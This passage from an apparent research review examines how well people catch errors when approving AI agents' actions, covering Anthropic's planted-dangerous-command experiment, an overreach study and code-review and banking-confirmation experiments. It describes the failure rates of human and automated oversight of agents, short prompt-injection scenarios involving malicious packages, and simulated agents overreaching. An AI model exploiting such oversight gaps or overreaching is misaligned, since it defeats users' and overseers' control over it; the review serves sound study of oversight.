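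What participants said and wrote about their decisions showed that they often checked the parts that were easy to verify and missed errors elsewhere. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, and four compared the agent's text with its screenshots.

The agent's four wrong answers show how little such checks could achieve. One question was which members of Apple's board had not held senior executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer has three. Looking up that person would confirm that they belonged in the answer but would not reveal the other two. When asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film that met certain conditions, the agent said that none did, although one did. Both errors were omissions, so there was no wrong item on the screen to check. The agent also put the saving from annual passes at the Philadelphia Museum of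 Art at $195 instead of $265, and it named the wrong investment fund in answer to a question about price changes. One participant, who could not tell whether the agent's search was complete, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

This is good evidence that people check selectively, but weaker evidence of how many errors they miss as a result. The researchers sorted comments into themes and did not record, for each missed error, whether the person had looked at the part that contained it.

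### One dangerous command in a coding session

Reviewing a web answer takes several minutes, but a coding agent's permission prompt may be a single line, and a reviewer may see hundreds of them in a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic had already acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that quantifies the problem. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check, which blocks commands that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

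Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%).

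| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed every command that the automated check let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, up from 89.0% for the check alone. This gain is smaller than the testers' overall refusal rate would suggest, because they refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the check had missed. Those commands were presumably harder for anyone to recognise.

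The experiment is also a rare test of capture-recapture, because Anthropic planted every error and so knows the true total. If the testers and the automated check are treated as two reviewers, the formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, when there were actually 1,053. It also implies that 35 were missed by both, about a third of the real number, 110.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, because testers were already approving about five in every six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. Part of the later decline may also come from differences in who reached 50 prompts. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the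 dangerous command appeared.

Refusing a command is also a coarse measure, because a refusal rate of 13.6% has several possible explanations. If people who read a clearly dangerous command recognise it nine times in ten, the testers read about 15% of the prompts. If they read every prompt, they may have recognised the danger in fewer than one in seven, or they may have recognised it more often and approved some commands anyway because the files belonged to nobody. A tester who deletes a folder in a practice environment loses nothing, whereas a developer might lose a week's work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful than usual. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of its results show which part of a command a person looked at.

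Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The figures omit how many harmless commands each side blocked, which a fair comparison needs because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The "clearly dangerous" commands are also exactly what the company built the check to catch, and an independent team might have chosen harder ones. Anthropic's usage records show that people approve 97% of prompts, which is consistent with inattentive clicking, but most of those prompts probably deserved approval.

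Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have largely dealt with it. Anthropic does not appear to have replied. Its article says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice may be sounder than one would expect from the 13.6% figure, since reviewing a few important changes is a different job from clicking through dozens of routine ones.

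Willison doubts auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, but the package that fetches the files is malicious and sends the user's data elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In both cases the prompt doesn't show the code that would run. Anthropic's experiment used commands whose danger was plain from the text, and the testers would probably have done worse with disguised ones.

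### Eighteen actions in an ordinary day

The independent study most similar to Anthropic's experiment had a less bleak result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's stated goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, data or amount involved.

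The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the unrequested ones, while testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The 34 also approved 94% of the actions the task required, so they weren't refusing at random. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read everyday English, had only 18 prompts, and could learn to expect problems because seven of those prompts were for unrequested actions. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time.

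Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post announcing the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would be glad of that call even though they hadn't asked for it. Without it, the overall approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32%. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, and measures people's preferences separately. This is clearer than mixing the two, but it means that the 40.3% doesn't measure inattention alone.

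A comparison between groups suggests that showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them more careful. For 44 participants, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions, all harmless, and left the other ten for the participants to review, including all seven unrequested ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the other group. A third group of 35 set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose to have the assistant ask each time, and when it asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. This figure leaves out some of the most cautious decisions, because people who had ruled out an action beforehand never saw a prompt for it. Still, thinking about permissions in advance did not make these participants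 stricter when the prompts came.

The session was too short to show much about fatigue, and the simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan's automated reviewer also had the advantage of a small, fixed set of actions. Yan cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded an agent's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. This is another reason not to treat Anthropic's 89% as a general rate.

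### Experiments that change a single field

None of these experiments took a correct action, changed one value in it, and recorded whether the reviewer noticed. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for a date, recipient or quantity entered by an agent. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could put an error in one random field of the twelve-field payment and log which sources each person opened, and that would be enough to measure c and d separately.

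In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 types of "dark patterns" on agents, on people, and on people supervising an agent. Dark patterns are web designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One type is the bad default, such as a consent box that the website has already ticked. An agent that leaves the box alone completes the form with one unwanted value in it, much like a wrong field in a payment. The supervisor passes the test only if someone changes the setting.

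Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even those that did sometimes put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped, but Tang and colleagues found that it took mental effort and narrowed people's attention, so the person and agent together still fell for some of the designs. A person following an agent's current step could easily miss a ticked box further down the page. However, these supervisors watched the agent work, and someone who sees only a finished form might do better or worse.

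*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used tasks more like the supplier payment. Its 248 participants worked with a simulated assistant on six jobs, including booking flights, arranging a television repair and paying off a credit card. The card payment involved the card's last five digits, a savings account number and a sum of $12,000. In some versions, participants could edit the plan before the assistant carried it out. In some versions, they also saw each proposed action with its details filled in, and could approve it, ask for a correction or enter the details themselves. Three of the six jobs began with a flawed plan.

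People who took part in planning or execution could fix some of the flaws, and results improved. But taking part did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. The researchers think that plausible plans misled participants, a problem similar to the one that reasonable processes caused in the Magentic-UI studies. The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the kinds of flaws have probably changed more than people's reactions to them.

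The scoring doesn't isolate fields, either. He and colleagues recorded whether the sequence of actions produced the right result, so a wrong account number and a forgotten step both count as one failure. They did find that, in some tasks, people who could edit the plan introduced errors where the assistant had made none. Refusal rates don't measure this harm.

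## Experiments on people reviewing code changes

Researchers can test reviewers of code more precisely than reviewers of web tasks. They can put one wrong line into a program that otherwise works, log what the reviewer does, and run the finished program to see whether the error is still there. *Looks Fine to Me* describes an unusually detailed experiment of this kind. Its 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate.

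Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt at each, so that two functions were correct, two contained a silent defect, and two had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail. Each function had to pass those tests before it could be handed over, but the researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic behaviour. Participants could reread the requirements, run the code on their own examples, edit it, or ask the agent about it.

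One result went missing, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%.

### How 43 defects got through

The researchers used the logs, the messages to the agent and the code that participants ran to trace how far each person got with each defect.

| Step | Tasks that reached it | Defects lost before it |
|---|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 6 |
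| A check relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these steps, at least one of them by reading the code and correcting it.

Almost everyone did some extra checking, so skipping it explains only six of the 43 misses. In the largest group, 23 tasks, the checks weren't specific to what the function was supposed to do. Participants reran the example that came with the task, or told the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. One participant said afterwards that they assumed the solution was correct when the tests passed.

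A check can also be relevant and still miss the defect. In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. Two tests with invented amounts show the difference:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| €50 approved, €20 cancelled | €50 | €50 |
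| €50 approved, €50 refunded | €0 | €50 |

The first test is sensible because the requirements mention cancelled charges, but the faulty code passes it. Only the second test exposes the defect. If we treat each rule as a field, a participant who ran only the first test checked the cancellation field but not the refund field.

These counts give rough estimates of c and d, which most earlier experiments could not separate. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of 71 tasks, so c was about 49%. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35, so d was about 86%. In 34 tasks the defect survived because nobody produced the right evidence, and in 5 because someone misread it.

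The logs can't show everything participants read. Someone who looked at the faulty line and thought it was fine would count as not having checked it, so the true detection rate is probably below 86%. Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze, but the published comparisons use general measures such as eye movements per minute, which did not reliably differ between fixed and missed defects.

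The results varied widely between tasks.

| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list, one entry per person | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
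| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The first defect is a single wrong comparison sign, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The overall rate might have been near 8% if all six defects had been like that one, or near 75% if all six had been like the refunds defect. The 39% therefore describes these six functions and is a poor guide to code in general.

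### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the function met all its requirements. For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), they answered 4 or 5. Confidence was slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, but the difference was too small for a low rating to be a useful warning of a missed one. Average confidence for the class-merging function, which only one person fixed, was 4.08.

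Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for defects they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a company using these ratings would have to compare each reviewer's rating with that reviewer's usual one.

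Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. The hardest defects to find did not get the shortest reviews. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class-merging function and only 6.1 on billing.

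Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found similar overconfidence in a task that involved no repair. An assertion is a line of code that automatically checks a condition that must be true, such as "the result is sorted". Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions written by a language model instead of reading all the code it writes. That saves effort only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

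In the experiment, 86 Python programmers were each given ten short functions, along with a description of each function and an assertion about its output. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In other words, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If one in ten assertions were wrong, reviewers working at those rates would reject about a quarter of the correct assertions, and about 7% of the ones they accepted would still be wrong, only slightly less than the original 10%.

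In the most lopsided case, the function had to return the items that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion required a shared number to appear twice in the answer if it appeared twice in the first list, so it would have rejected a correct result. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong.

Ten other programmers did a similar task while thinking aloud. They tended to find assertions easier to judge when they could match each condition to one in the function's description. By doing this, one participant noticed that an assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. This matching is close to full-field verification, and it caught an omission, the kind of error that people reviewing Magentic-UI's answers often missed. The omission was probably easier to catch because the description listed what should be there,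 whereas nobody had given the web users a complete list of recipes or board members. Matching seems to help less when every condition is present but one is subtly wrong, as in the duplicates example.

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but these explanations did not help overall, and even accurate ones brought no significant improvement over having none. People were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with accurate comments, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). They judged 54% of assertions correctly with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, though this difference may be due to chance. An approval prompt that summarises a payment and leaves out a field might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test one.

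Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. This difference suggests that catching an error takes longer than missing it. It is better evidence for this than the 10.8-minute figure, because participants didn't have to fix anything.

The two studies had different results on experience. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers judged assertions better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The larger study used assertions from GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer models may make errors that are rarer but harder to see.

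Programmers make much quicker decisions with code completion, which suggests the next line as they type and lets them accept it by pressing Tab. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a version that occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that lowers a counter when the program needs to raise it. The 55 students who used the tool in a programming class did not know beforehand about these seeded errors, or "attention checks".

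Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab also failed more of the checks (rank correlation 0.73). This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the figure suggests, because a student who accepts nearly everything will also accept the wrong lines, so part of the correlation is built into the measure. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

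Failing the checks was also only weakly related to whether the finished program worked (−0.17). One likely reason is that the students could still change code after accepting it. On average, they accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged and edited another 17.7 immediately after accepting them, and they could run the program as often as they liked. An employee who approves a payment usually can't correct the decision afterward.

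### Caution after a visible failure

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* followed interviews with 12 regular AI users. Several had not noticed how little they were checking until something went visibly wrong. One recalled that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment therefore tested whether a visible failure made people more careful on later tasks.

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each function was, but they call the result suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people. Across all the tasks, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before seeing a visible failure as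 afterwards.

Seeing their own results may have had a more lasting effect on participants. Halfway through, they were shown how they had done on their first three functions. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% after. They did extra checking about as often (on 92% of tasks before and 91% after), but they recognised the defect more often. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, suspected a trap from then on. Because every participant saw their results, the study can't separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of practice.

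### Where reviewers look in a change

The functions in these experiments were short, but a code change often runs through several files. Tools such as GitHub show the files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this order affects the review, using records from open-source projects and an experiment on 106 people, most of them professional developers.

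In the records, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of each change and whether a file contained tests. The relationship was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.20. Comments are also an imperfect measure, because a reviewer can comment on a file's style and miss the bug in it.

The experiment directly measured whether participants found bugs. They reviewed a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, without being told that the first and last files each contained a bug. The researchers swapped those two files for roughly half of the participants. One bug was in a function that should have given a discount to customers at levels 2 to 4 but left out level 2. The other was a missing instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK.

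| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount leaves out level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong UK shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the shipping bug is small enough to be due to chance. For the discount bug, Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of finding it when it was in the last file. Odds are the ratio of finds to misses, and the probability of finding the bug fell by about two-fifths, from 61% to 36%. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites the same result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected, which confuses odds with probability and omits the unclear result for the shipping bug.

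On average, participants had the first file on their screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so most did reach the last file. The lower detection there may reflect tired or hurried reading more than skipping, although a file can be on the screen without anyone reading it. More than 70% of participants said that position had not affected whether they found the bugs, so reviewers may be poor at noticing this effect in themselves.

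The earlier calculation assumed that catching one error makes catching another neither more nor less likely, and the counts support this for two unrelated bugs in separate files. Of the 106 participants, 49% found the discount bug and 47% found the shipping bug. If the two were independent, about 25 people should have found both, and 26 did. The assumption might fail for errors with a common cause.

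Some reviewers don't read the files in the order listed. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for signs that reviewers follow other orders, such as starting with the largest change. Those reviewers would read a different file last and would probably miss errors in different places.

An automated reviewer's comments can also steer human reviewers' attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems ranging from poor structure to serious bugs. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from a review by ChatGPT (running on GPT-4). A third group of reviews started from one that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as an AI's work.

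ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started with these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without a review. They added very little to what ChatGPT had already found. If they had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest, the total would have been about 71%. That estimate is optimistic because it mixes an average with a median and assumes the remaining problems were no harder for people to find.

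Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Across 24 reviews in each group, they commented on 371 different lines, while developers working alone commented on 484. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in both groups, but the assisted ones overlapped more. Two colleagues who start from the same automated review are therefore likely to miss the same errors, which makes the second review less valuable.

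One of the bugs that ChatGPT missed made a number converter use base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). The assisted reviews contained more comments, but the additional ones were mostly about minor matters. The assisted reviews took no less time, and the developers were no more confident in them.

Newer models would surely find more than 42%. Reviewers could then report most of the errors by repeating what the model found, as those who received the complete list did. The remaining errors would be in places the model hadn't marked, where this experiment suggests people are less inclined to look.

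### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether a reviewer looked at a line of code, which comments and screen logs can't. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the output of an invented AI tool and varied which participants saw each label.

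Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled code, by up to 60% in the more complex sections. But the jumps between resting points, which get shorter when people read in detail, were about the same length with and without the label. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without inspecting it more thoroughly. In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same standards to both kinds of code.

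The label may have drawn attention for reasons unrelated to AI. It highlighted the section and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether looking longer helped reviewers find more faults.

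They also summarise earlier gaze studies that found stronger effects. Bertram and colleagues reported that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the change. If they did the same with a silent defect, they would be looking at the evidence least likely to reveal it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew the code came from a language model searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. Chandrika and colleagues found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but this is a correlation, and spotting a bug may have made people look longer.

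None of this gives a detection rate for a line that a reviewer has definitely read.

### Short tasks and large codebases

Experimenters usually remove the connections that make large codebases hard to review. Khojah and colleagues cut code that depended on other files, and Fregnan and colleagues made sure that the two files containing bugs were not linked. This lets them isolate the effect of a label or a position, but it excludes errors that reviewers can find only by comparing distant pieces of code. Suppose an agent changes a function to return prices in cents instead of euros. Each line of the diff may be correct, but an invoice program outside the diff may still expect euros.

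Whether reviewers catch such errors may also depend more on the individual. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people with greater working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places, and in which larger, more complex changes led to worse reviews. Fregnan and colleagues expected a file's position to matter more in longer changes, but limited the changes in their experiment to five files because they feared that participants would give up. These short tasks also provide little evidence about the fatigue of reviewing code all day.

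In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the functions had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants probably met errors far more often than most reviewers do and may have been more alert. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Developers working on their own product have more to lose, know the code better and may have colleagues who also review it. These differences could affect the result in opposite directions, so we can't assume that 39% is too high or too low for professional work.

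Researchers have begun to use larger codebases. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 people worked on a large open-source project, but they were fixing bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot rather than approving a finished change. *Looks Fine to Me* calls for studies of naturally occurring failures in larger codebases, using current agents.

There is evidence about real defects in a large codebase for changes written by people. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. The kinds of defect that reviewers caught differed significantly from the kinds they missed, which fits the large differences between the six Python functions. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch,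 because the researchers collected the two groups separately and the second group can include only defects that somebody eventually found.

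## Experiments on people checking payments, codes and drafted messages

Researchers who study online banking have changed one value in a correct transfer and recorded whether the person confirming it noticed. This kind of experiment is missing for AI agents. The participants were bank customers checking forms, and their task differed from reviewing an agent's work in two ways that affect how far the results apply. First, most participants had entered the transfer themselves, so they had seen the right account number a minute earlier, whereas an employee approving an agent's payment may never have seen it. Second, several of the experiments simulated fraud. A fraudster has to substitute the number of an account they control, while an agent's mistake can take any form, including a single wrong digit.

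### One wrong digit or several

Many banks used to confirm transfers by text message. After the customer entered a transfer, the bank sent a message with the amount, the destination account and a one-time code, and the customer copied the code into the website. The message showed the details the bank had received, so if malware on the customer's computer had changed the account number, the wrong number would appear and a customer who noticed it could cancel.

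AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested this safeguard on people playing customers of a simulated bank. The study had 92 participants, according to Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, 21% of simulated attacks succeeded when at least five digits of the account number in the message were wrong (the "obvious" attack), and 61% succeeded when a single digit was wrong (the "stealthy" attack).

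The size of the larger change is slightly uncertain. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes the smaller change as one digit in eight and the larger as half the digits. That would make the larger change four digits, which doesn't match the press account.

Together, the two results help to separate customers who didn't look at the number from those who looked but missed the error. Anyone who looked had a good chance of noticing that half of the number was wrong. If everyone who looked did notice, then customers looked 79% of the time and caught the single wrong digit in about half of those cases (39 out of 79). If some looked and still missed the large change, then customers who looked caught the single wrong digit less often than that. Customers who never looked therefore account for at most 21 percentage points of the 61% of single-digit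 errors that were missed.

The rest may have compared only part of the number. On the payment form an account number is one field, but a reviewer can check it partially too. Suppose a customer compares a few of the eight digits, chosen at random, and always notices a difference in those:

| Digits compared | Chance of catching one wrong digit | Chance of catching four wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
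| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 of 8 | 25% | 79% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 99% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

If four in five customers compared a random half of the digits and the others compared none, they would catch 79% of the large changes and 40% of the small ones, almost exactly the observed rates. Other explanations fit as well, such as customers reading every digit carelessly. In practice, people don't choose digits at random. Those who check only the two ends of a long number can be deceived by anyone who can make the ends match, and some cryptocurrency owners have lost large sums this way.

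Alhanahnah and Chadwick regard a one-digit change as the worst case, because a thief would need luck or cunning to get an account whose number differs from the real one by a single digit. Such a change is more realistic as a model of an honest copying mistake. But international account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits, and software that tests them will reject any number with one wrong digit. A wrong IBAN for Northgate on the payment form that had passed this test would probably be another company's number, or an old one, and would differ from the right one in many places. The 21% figure is then more relevant, though the employee would have to look up the right number first, which the customers in the experiment didn't have to do.

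### Who looked at the account number, and who at the amount

*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Paulisch, Schmuntzsch and Rötting, 2017), a study at the Technical University of Berlin, recorded which fields people checked when confirming bank transfers. Participants confirmed each transfer with either a text message or a small device that reads the transfer from the computer screen and displays it. In one scenario, the transfer details changed in the background. In that scenario, 65% of participants didn't compare the account number on the phone or device with the one they were supposed to enter, and 70% didn't check the amount. In all, 71% either missed the fraud or noticed it only after the money had gone.

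Of the participants, 35% compared the account number, 30% checked the amount and 29% stopped the fraud in time. Between 35% and 65% did at least one of the two checks, depending on how many did both. If nobody noticed the fraud without checking, between 45% and 83% of those who checked something caught it. The upper end is close to the 86% detection rate estimated above for the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The lower end would mean that many people checked and still missed the change, or checked a field that was correct. Paulisch and colleagues reported these results in slides that don't give the number of participants, so the percentages could be quite imprecise.

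The Berlin participants caught errors in the amount no more often than errors in the account number, which is surprising because the amount usually stands out. They may have seen no reason to check either field, since they had just typed both.

The device caused some of the neglect. It often failed to read the transfer from the screen, and getting it to work took all of the participants' attention. Once it worked, they had what Paulisch and colleagues call tunnel vision and wanted to finish quickly. An employee whose agent fills in a form after three failed attempts could react similarly. Participants also said that time pressure led them to skip checks and that the length of the account number was a problem.

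People were more careful when asked to look for trouble. In another part of the project, participants saw pictures of five online banking situations, including a transfer with a manipulated account number, and judged each for signs of security or attack. In this task, 28% would have used the code without checking the amount or account number, compared with 65% and 70% in the live transfers. The measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that inspection tasks are a poor guide to how people behave when they want to pay a bill.

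Noticing a discrepancy didn't always protect people. Paulisch and colleagues describe a dangerous line of reasoning among participants who spotted the fraud, which was to cancel, log in again, re-enter the data, and trust the device if the error came back. They took a repeated error for a quirk of the machine, when it was the strongest evidence that something was wrong. People would naturally reason the same way about an agent that enters the same wrong account number on every attempt.

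In another scenario, a message told participants to send back a transfer. Here, by contrast, 44% didn't recognise the attack but only 12% sent the money. Some noticed that the recipients didn't match, and others thought the wording didn't sound like a bank. An odd detail can therefore stop someone who doesn't know what is wrong, but only if it is visible and they read it.

### Comparing a payment with itself

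A customer can compare every digit of an account number and still approve a fraudulent transfer. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the confirmation method they used with their own bank. On the second transfer, simulated malware secretly replaced the payee's account number and displayed the fraudulent details on the page that asked for the one-time code.

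There were now three places to find an account number:

| Source | Account number it showed |
|---|---|
| Invoice | Correct |
| Confirmation page on the computer | Fraudulent |
| Customer's confirmation device | Fraudulent |

The page and the device showed the same details, so a customer who compared the two would find a match and approve. The customer could detect the fraud only by checking the invoice. Haupert and Gabert found the attack highly effective. Many participants used the details on the screen as their reference, and a majority didn't verify the transfers at all. Participants seemed less likely to fall for the attack if they had a technical background, or had experience with certain confirmation methods or with several methods.

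A participant who compared the page with the device had checked the field, so c in the earlier formula was 1. But d was 0, and reading more carefully would not have raised it.

*Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (Haupert, 2019), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, concludes that participants often didn't know which steps mattered for security, and that banks are part of the problem because they sometimes give customers misleading information. Practice varied even within one bank. In April 2019, Sparkasse Nürnberg's confirmation page showed full transfer details to customers who confirmed by text message or app. It showed none to customers who used a card reader, so they had one less misleading source to compare with.

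This is probably the most useful of the banking experiments for designing approval screens for agents. If the agent reads an invoice, extracts the account number and fills in the payment, a screen that shows "invoice details" beside "payment details" may be taking both from the agent's reading. In that case, the two will match even if the agent opened the wrong invoice. The participant who checked a pizza order against Magentic-UI's log made the same kind of comparison, though no attacker was involved.

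### Hearing the number as well as seeing it

People may also miss a wrong digit because they see what they expect. Alhanahnah and Chadwick tried to prevent this with a confirmation device that spoke the account number and amount as well as displaying them. Ten master's students copied five transfers from a sheet of paper and confirmed them on a simulated device with only a display, then did five more with a device that also spoke. The researchers told them the study was about usability. In each set, the simulated bank altered one digit of one account number.

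Seven of the ten people missed the change with the display alone, and four missed it with speech added. With only ten people, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. Everyone also used the device with speech second, so anyone who had caught the first error had reason to be suspicious.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick then ran a larger online trial to settle the matter. They recruited paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave each one device, with either a display or speech, and altered one account number in five, changing anything from a single digit to the whole number. Overall, 12% of participants with the display and 33% of those with speech spotted the change. Speech did better at every size of change except a single digit, the case where it had seemed to help the students.

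The low detection rates in this trial are weak evidence about careful reviewers. The researchers kept only 413 of the 2,249 submissions. Many workers had entered the transfers wrongly, and many had rejected all five to finish sooner. But the researchers couldn't identify workers who had accepted all five without checking them, so those workers stayed in the sample and lowered the detection rate.

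Alhanahnah and Chadwick recommended a device that some German banks already used. Customers retyped part of the transfer details on the device, and the bank rejected the payment if the two entries differed, so nobody had to notice the mismatch.

### Long codes

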